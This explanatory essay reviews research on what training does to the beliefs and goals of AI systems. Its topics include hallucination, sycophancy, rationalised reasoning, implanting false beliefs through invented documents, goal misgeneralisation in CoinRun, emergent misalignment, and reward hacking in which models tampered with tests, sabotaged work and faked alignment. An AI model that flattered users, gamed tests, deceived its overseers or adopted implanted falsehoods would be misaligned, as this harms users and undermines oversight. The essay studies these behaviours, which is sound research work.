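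A language model that has learned only to predict text is harder to divide into beliefs and goals. During training, its probabilities for the next word are predictions about what somebody wrote. When the model writes, it uses the same probabilities to choose its own words. Training it to predict better therefore also changes its behaviour, and it need not have a separate goal that this training leaves unchanged. If developers then reward it for writing helpful answers, its probabilities no longer simply predict what people would write.

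## How accurate the beliefs of trained AI systems are

When a language model writes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, it may believe this, or it may only have learned that people tend to write it. Pretraining, the first stage of its training, scores it only on how well it predicts what people write, including their mistakes.

A language model may keep track of which sentences are true because this helps it predict text. Some critics conclude that language models can't have beliefs because all they do is predict words, but Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) reply in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that this confuses what a system's training rewards with how the system earns the reward. Natural selection, for example, favoured whatever passed on our ancestors' genes, and people came to track the truth about many things along the way.

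### What would count as a belief

We can't discover a model's beliefs by offering it bets, since it can't spend the winnings and may not want them. But researchers can read every number inside it, which nobody can do with a human brain. They often train a "probe", a small separate program that tries to tell from those numbers whether the sentence the model is processing is true. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether a probe has found something like a belief:

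- It should be accurate about settled facts that the model has had plenty of opportunity to learn.
- It should be coherent. If the model counts "Paris is in France" as true, it should count "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence shouldn't change the verdict.
- It should be uniform, so that the same way of reading it works for cities, numbers and everything else.
- The model should use it in working out what to write.

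A probe can meet one standard and fail another. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built probes that were right more than 80% of the time. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, so the probes were evidently detecting something other than truth. Even a coherent probe might be detecting which sentences most Westerners believe rather than which are true.

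Accuracy is one of the standards for attributing beliefs to a model, so it follows that models with beliefs are right about many settled facts. The standards don't determine how accurate models are on harder questions, or whether their accuracy improves as they become more capable.

### Forecasting

Forecasting is a useful test because a model can't copy the answer from its training text. The forecasting site Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI "bots" and professional forecasters give probabilities for the same events, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professionals. A score of zero means that the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means that the professionals did better:

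| Tournament | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus found that professional forecasters were too far ahead of bots for luck to be a plausible explanation. By summer 2026, luck could easily explain the remaining gap. The best individual professionals still lead, but only four of the ten beat every bot that summer, down from nine in the spring.

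The bots showed no clear improvement over the first four tournaments, although developers were releasing better models throughout. According to Metaculus, the maker of the winning bot in spring 2026 says it runs several kinds of news search and combines forecasts from repeated runs. Metaculus's own simpler bots, which give a model a news summary and a standard prompt, all finished outside the top ten. Some of the bots' later improvement may therefore come from better evidence and engineering instead of better models.

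The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion using other questions, but its human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. *Not So Fast*, a reply from the rival forecasting organisation Good Judgment, objects that a standard database can settle many of the supposedly real-world questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

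Even so, this is the best evidence here that accuracy rises with capability. A forecaster can't improve its score by persuading a judge, because forecasts are scored against what actually happens.

### Why models make things up

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. People call such plausible falsehoods "hallucinations".

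Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining would lead to errors even if the training text contained none. A model could avoid saying anything false by always writing "I don't know", but it would then be bad at predicting what people write. To predict well, it has to produce sentences like the ones it has seen, including sentences about birthdays. Nothing else about a person reveals her birthday, so a model can't work out birthdays it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already argued that good predictors of text should make such errors under ideal conditions.

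A model can give a false answer without having a false belief. A model that gives each date a probability of 1/365 represents its uncertainty accurately. But if it then picks a date using those probabilities, its answer will be false 364 times out of 365. DeepSeek's three different answers about Kalai's birthday look more like random picks of this kind than like a firm belief.

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests reward guessing. Suppose two models take a test with 100 questions. Each knows 60 of the answers and has a one in four chance of guessing any of the others correctly:

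1. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a model that admits when it doesn't know gets 60. A model that guesses can expect 60 + 40 × 0.25 = 70, although it will give about 30 wrong answers.
2. If each wrong answer also loses a point, the first model still gets 60, but the second can expect only 60 + 10 − 30 = 40.

Kalai and colleagues suggest announcing a level of confidence *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. If a model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is:

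> *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being correct has an expected score above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With a penalty of 9 points, it should answer only if it is more than 90% sure. With no penalty, it should answer whenever it has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

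A model taking one of these tests is like Owens's quiz contestant, who should guess but needn't believe his guess. The tests reward a model for finding the most likely answer, but not for estimating accurately how likely that answer is to be right. A more capable model will need to guess less often, but the tests still reward guessing on the questions it can't answer.

### Agreeing with the user

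After pretraining, developers often reward a model for answers that people rate highly, and people tend to like agreement. This can make models sycophantic, agreeing too readily with what a user seems to think. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes adopting a user's opinions from "factual" sycophancy, in which a model first corrects a false claim and then accepts it when the user pushes back.

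When a model comes to agree with a user, it is hard to say whether its belief has changed, because what the user says is also evidence. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) suggests that some of this agreement depends on how uncertain the model was initially. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models give in more often when a claim appears to have more support or comes from a source that sounds more reliable. When a reliable source contradicts the user, they more often side with the source. This looks like ordinary learning from testimony, so a less sycophantic model might also respond less to new information.

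Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found that a user's stated opinion enters a model's computation early and influences which answer the model retrieves. Disabling the parts of the model responsible for this greatly reduced sycophancy but left factual accuracy largely intact. When the user just asks "Are you sure?" without stating an opinion, other parts suppress the correct answer the model had already given. In both cases the model seems to keep the knowledge it needs to answer correctly, so training it on neutral factual questions might do little to reduce its sycophancy.

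Models also invent reasons for answers they have adopted on other grounds. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) added hints to multiple-choice questions. Models sometimes switched to the suggested option and justified it without mentioning the hint. A probe that examined the model before it wrote any reasoning could predict when this would happen as well as another model that read all the reasoning. The models therefore seem to have written at least some of their reasoning to justify an answer they were already leaning towards.

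Rewards can encourage motivated reasoning. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) rewarded models for one kind of choice and then told them to follow principles favouring the opposite. Models with more of the reward training argued their way around the principles more often.

### Implanting false beliefs

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of trying to make a model believe a falsehood: stating it in the model's instructions, editing particular numbers inside the model, and training the model on 40,000 invented documents that treat it as true. Some of the 24 falsehoods tested are plausible news, and others are absurd, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

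One of the falsehoods was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see how deeply a model believed this, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance costs. They also told it that its training had included something false, and they used a second model to argue with it over four turns.

Editing mostly failed to make the model adopt the falsehood. When the falsehood was only in its instructions, the model used it but often abandoned it under pressure. After training on the invented documents, the model usually kept to the falsehood and sometimes tried to persuade the second model of it. In a separate experiment, making a model reason for longer had no consistent effect. The model might recall that 350°F was the usual advice and still choose 450°F.

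Falsehoods that contradicted basic knowledge were more fragile. A model that had learned a false law of gravity used it in physics problems, but could identify it as a mistake when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Probes trained to distinguish implanted falsehoods from truths usually succeeded, but they failed for most of the invented news.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a single model to believe whatever they put in a marked part of its prompt. They tested it on claims it had never seen and counted how often it acted on them without mentioning their source. On simple questions, the original model did this 9% of the time. The figure rose to 65% after training with 100 other claims and 86% after training with 10,000. But these beliefs were easier to dislodge under pressure than beliefs implanted by separate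 training. Rewarding the model for not mentioning the prompt raised the figure further, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that it also makes the figure a less reliable sign of belief.

In both studies, training made the model fit the text it was given, without testing the text's claims by, for example, baking a cake. Slocum and colleagues found some evidence that their method works better on larger models, which suggests that being a better learner doesn't protect a model from false claims. Its other knowledge gives it some protection. A false law of gravity would conflict with what the model has learned about orbits, tides and falling objects, whereas an invented news event may conflict with almost nothing. The theorems about world models don't rule out such errors, because they apply only to agents that succeed at their goals, and an agent that acted on the false belief about baking would burn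 its cakes.

### Discounting evidence during a task

A model may also misread evidence that it can interpret correctly. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the AI company Anthropic examined tests whose instructions wrongly implied that everything the models could reach was simulated. One model kept describing its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic then showed each piece of evidence by itself to separate copies of the same model. The copies took 79% of it as a sign that the surroundings were real, while the original model had done so for about 1% during the task. For a second model, the figures were 66% and 31%.

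Part of this gap may be honest error. The copies saw each item without the misleading instructions, so they had less reason to expect a simulation. The first model also often did not consider whether its surroundings were real. But so much evidence on one side should eventually have outweighed the instructions.

Motivated belief seems a better explanation of the second model's behaviour. The model tested its surroundings at length and reached the wrong conclusion, and when Anthropic questioned it afterwards, it always admitted at least some bias. When Anthropic replayed an early part of the task and offered a way to abandon it without penalty, the model always accepted. This suggests that its drive to finish the task had influenced how it read the evidence.

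The first model seems to have been reckless as well. In replays of one decision, stronger evidence that its surroundings were real led it to say they might be real about 88% of the time, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. A false belief can't fully explain this, because the model went ahead even when it recognised the possibility. It reliably abandoned its original plan only when it was told explicitly that the surroundings were real. Anthropic first said that the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation, but now describes the problem as a mixture of biased reasoning and recklessness.

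Anthropic found no single cause of the bias in its training. The bias didn't become more common over the training runs Anthropic examined, and the company's newer models show less of it. This decrease may be due to training aimed at how models behave, since adding more of that training reduced the bias. We therefore can't assume that greater capability was responsible.

### Which errors capability pressure removes

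Suppose developers train a model to run a bakery and score it on how many good cakes it sells. Training will tend to correct a false belief that cakes should bake at 450°F. It won't correct false beliefs about the birthdays of people who never order a cake, because these don't affect the score.

Other errors persist because the scoring rewards them. If the developers also score the model on how customers rate its advice, it may learn to praise customers' bad recipes. If they test it on baking facts and give no credit for "I don't know", it will learn to guess. If they penalise late orders more than faulty ones, it may learn to explain away signs that the oven is broken.

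In many of these cases, the model could know the truth and say something else. Knowing what a customer hopes to hear helps in flattering her about a recipe, but selling good cakes is easier if one knows that the recipe is terrible. A more capable model could know more about both her hopes and the recipe, and could praise it more convincingly.

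## What training does to the goals of AI systems

The bakery model learns to flatter its customers because its developers reward flattery. But a system can acquire an unintended goal even when its developers reward exactly what they want, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In a new situation, the system keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded.

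### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to play it. The network got 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. The levels varied too much for it to succeed by memorising moves, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

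The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin, though it sometimes touched it by accident. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the same kind of training got the coin about 59% of the time, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. This small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

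This is the clearest example we have of an agent that is skilled but pursues an unintended goal. The developers rewarded the right thing, the agent's skill carried over to the new levels, and only the position of the coin had changed. If the agent had run into the monsters instead, we would have concluded only that it couldn't cope with new levels.

We are inferring the agent's goal from its behaviour, so it may have wanted the coin and been wrong about where to find it. Langosco and colleagues tried a version in which the agent could walk through the wall at the end. The coin had always been next to that wall, so an agent that expected to find it there should have stopped. Instead, the agent went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. This suggests a tendency to move right, although an agent that hadn't found the coin might also keep looking.

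The agent may not have had a single goal. One part of the network chose its moves, while another estimated how much reward was coming. The second part gave its highest estimates when the agent was just to the left of the wall, whether or not a coin was in view. The two parts had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

Langosco and colleagues found similar results in other games:

| What training rewarded | What changed in the test | What the agent did |
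|---|---|---|
| Reaching cheese, always in the top right corner of a maze | The cheese was anywhere in the maze | Went to the top right corner |
| Reaching a yellow line | The maze had a yellow gem and a red line | Usually went to the gem (89% of the time) |
| Opening chests with keys, when keys were scarce | Keys were plentiful and chests were scarce | Collected keys it had no use for |

In the last game, the agent seems to have come to value keys for their own sake, though they were useful only for opening chests.

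All of this fits the claim that systems with different goals can get the same score in training. But the problem was easy to reduce. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went after it much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to learn to collect coins anywhere.

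These results support the critics who say that training can correct goals as well as beliefs if it tests them. But developers have to know what to vary, and a little variation isn't always enough. In the maze, the agent kept relying on the cheese's usual location until the researchers spread the cheese over quite a large area.

### Narrow training and broad changes

The CoinRun agent began its training knowing nothing, but a language model has already learned a great deal about people, which affects what further training does to it.

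In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained the language model GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the model told users to electrocute themselves and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

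*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control in which Betley's team presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared, so the code alone doesn't explain it. The original training seems to have taught the model something about the kind of assistant that would give insecure code to people who hadn't asked for it.

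Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for ways to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank. They also found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better.

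These models behaved like villains, which are common in human writing, and none of them pursued an arbitrary goal such as counting grains of sand. This doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis, which is only about what is possible, but it suggests that what a model has already learned makes some goals much easier for training to produce than others.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) question the persona explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Before any of the bad training, they compared a model's internal response to a test question with its internal response to the bad training data. The more similar the two were, the more malicious the model's answer tended to be after training, with an average correlation of 0.73. They found no such pattern when they told a model to act evil. Rewriting the same bad content in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, roughly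 halved the misalignment on average. Whichever explanation is right, the outcome depends heavily on the data and on what the model had already learned.

We also don't know how easy the effect is to reverse. Wang and colleagues used about 200 harmless examples to remove it from a model trained on insecure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first needed only 40 examples of good financial advice. But their good answers were much longer than their bad ones, and when they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared.

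Emergent misalignment also has no clear connection with capability. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models are more prone to it, but in November 2026 Domingues and colleagues tested eight models on 13 sets of training data and found no clear relationship with size. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result, the models' averages ranged from 0.001 to 0.565. These figures are rough because the researchers trained each model only once on each dataset. Their training method may also have had less effect on the model with the lowest score, and the model with the highest score had lost some of its general ability.

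### Training a model to say what it doesn't believe

A model's beliefs can influence how training changes its conduct. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained a model on wrong answers to harmless questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. As the mathematical answers became more wrong, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%. The model lost little of its general ability. After training, it gave wrong answers when it had to write them itself, but it still assigned a higher probability to the true answers in multiple-choice tests.

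The researchers then trained the model on false versions of 12 recent events, using two kinds of text for each. They produced one kind by telling a model to assert the falsehood and never admit it was false, and the other by giving it a coherent story in which the falsehood was true. For 11 of the 12 events, the text based on the coherent story caused less misalignment, and the model generally came to believe the falsehood more deeply.

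Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that a model becomes misaligned because it learns to assert things it doesn't believe. This can't be the whole explanation, because the first kind of text caused more misalignment even when the model's beliefs were equally strong. Still, their explanation implies that developers can't predict how a text will change a model's conduct without knowing what the model believes. A safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of each false dataset, because nothing in the data looked harmful.

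### When cheating spreads

Developers often train a model to write code by rewarding it when its programs pass a set of tests. The model may learn to cheat, for example by tampering with the tests. This is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the developers wanted.

In late 2025, Anthropic reported that learning to reward hack could lead a model to much worse behaviour. Its researchers trained a model on documents describing ways to cheat, then on coding tasks that the company uses in real training. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the model went on to sabotage work, cooperate with malicious people and fake agreement with its developers' aims.

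Anthropic could prevent this by stopping the cheating or by adding more varied safety training. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable also worked. This resembles the security course, since the model learned the same behaviour without learning that it was the kind of assistant that breaks the rules.

Other researchers have found weaker effects. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) repeated the study at the UK's AI Security Institute with publicly available models. The models learned to cheat, but a reader commenting on the researchers' post pointed out that misalignment was rare on all but one of the tests. Asking the models to cheat also produced the most misalignment on average, which seems to contradict Anthropic's result. Wang and colleagues found that cheating on real coding tasks made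 a model more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious.

Cheating therefore doesn't always spread to a model's other behavior, and we don't know exactly when it does. Anthropic's documents may have mattered, because they gave the model a description of what it was doing. Rewarding a model for passing tests did not by itself determine what else it would learn to do.

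### Do capable models come to want the same things?

All these experiments deliberately changed a model's behaviour. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) instead measured what existing models prefer. They repeatedly asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes from a set of 500 that included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property.

More capable models gave more consistent answers. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes produced circular preferences, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. More capable models also had preferences more similar to one another's, and some of these preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life.

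Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models' preferences became alike because their developers trained them on much of the same text. More capable models may absorb more of the preferences in that text, as well as more of the facts. If capability itself made preferences converge, goals would be less free than the asymmetry between beliefs and goals implies. But Mazeika and colleagues also retrained a model to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the change carried over to new questions. This would be surprising if a model's level of capability fixed its preferences.

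It is also unclear how stable the preferences are. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make similar choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no particular task. The models' broad ranking of outcomes hardly changed. For example, saving lives stayed above receiving money, which stayed above going into debt. But for a typical pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would trade one for the other differed between settings by a factor of about two and a half.

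When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing a death for six of the seven regions tested, but it did so for none of them when writing a news article or a Reddit post. Trhlik and colleagues allow that a model may be responding to what it thinks the user expects. If so, its answers partly reflect its beliefs about the user's expectations, and it would be a mistake to infer from its choices a fixed value for one life relative to another.

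Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a harder test of consistency. If a model prefers a treatment that relieves most of a patient's pain over a new library, it should be at least as likely to prefer a treatment that relieves all of the pain. The researchers wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. On average, the models' choices followed the right order in only 59.5% of these comparisons. Larger models did not reliably do better, and GPT-5.4 did worse than its smaller version, GPT-5.4-Mini.

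One small dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure, so this test may exaggerate the inconsistency. In most cases, the models were still clearly more likely to choose the better versions. Ajayi and colleagues also found that all three GPT-5.4 models became more consistent when they could reason before answering. Reasoning is a kind of capability, so capability may help make preferences coherent even if size doesn't. But an agent can rank red, grey and black squirrels consistently in any order, so we can't infer which goals it will have from its coherence.

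### Is there evidence for the pessimistic case?

Yudkowsky and Soares predict in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AIs trained by present methods will have preferences very different from ours, and will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book relies on parables and an analogy with evolution instead of evidence. They say that nobody can test a theory on current systems if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent ones.

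They also think the evidence we have supports the opposite view. When chatbots blackmail people, cheat or praise Hitler, they are behaving like bad people rather than aliens. Millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. We don't believe that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office is planning to poison everyone unless we have specific evidence, even though it's possible.

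Like other critics, Barnett and colleagues think that gradient descent is more like human learning than like evolution. If a child grows up in a culture that condemns lending money at interest, she will probably condemn it too. In their view, "You do get what you train for." They add that developers have made language models much easier to control by releasing them and fixing the problems they found.

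The complaint about evidence has some merit. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the AI Security Institute found that many tests for AI scheming relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. Emergent misalignment also fits the claim that AI's vices are human ones, and Li and colleagues could partly predict it from the training data.

But the experiments in this section include controls, and they show that developers don't always get what they train for. The CoinRun agent got points only for coins. Betley's team trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and that task didn't require it to argue for wiping out humanity. The asymmetry between beliefs and goals also doesn't depend on goals being alien. As one reader of the essay pointed out, a superintelligent human with selfish preferences could be dangerous too.

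The comparison with the colleague leaves out why we trust her. We know a lot about people who bake for their colleagues, and nobody has spent months adjusting her brain to make her seem friendly. Developers do train chatbots to seem friendly, so friendly answers are weaker evidence of what a chatbot wants. But doubt about what a chatbot wants isn't evidence that it wants something terrible, and Yudkowsky and Soares need more than that doubt to support their prediction.

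Fixing problems as they appear works well for problems people can see. Domingues and colleagues cite work showing that some remedies for emergent misalignment only hide it. The model passes the standard tests but misbehaves when a prompt contains certain cues. More thorough testing may catch some of these cases, just as moving the coin in one level out of fifty greatly improved the CoinRun agent's behaviour. But Langosco's team already knew they had to vary the coin's position.
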